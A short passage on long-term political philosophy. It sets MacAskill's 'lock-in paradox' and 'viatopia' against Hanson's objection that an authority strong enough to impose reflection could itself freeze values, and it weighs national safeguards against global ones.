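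These measures need some permanence, since a rule that all laws expire achieves little if the next government can repeal it. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent something worse from being locked in. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls the state he wants to protect "viatopia", in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to impose a long period of reflection, could itself stop values from changing.

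The objection applies much less to a legislature that puts an expiry date in its own bill than to a world body that decides how large a country may grow. Expiry dates and waiting periods can work country by country, and if one country designs them badly, the others don't have to copy it. But one country's safeguards can't stop a rival from making its own mistake permanent, and Hanson fears the measures that could.
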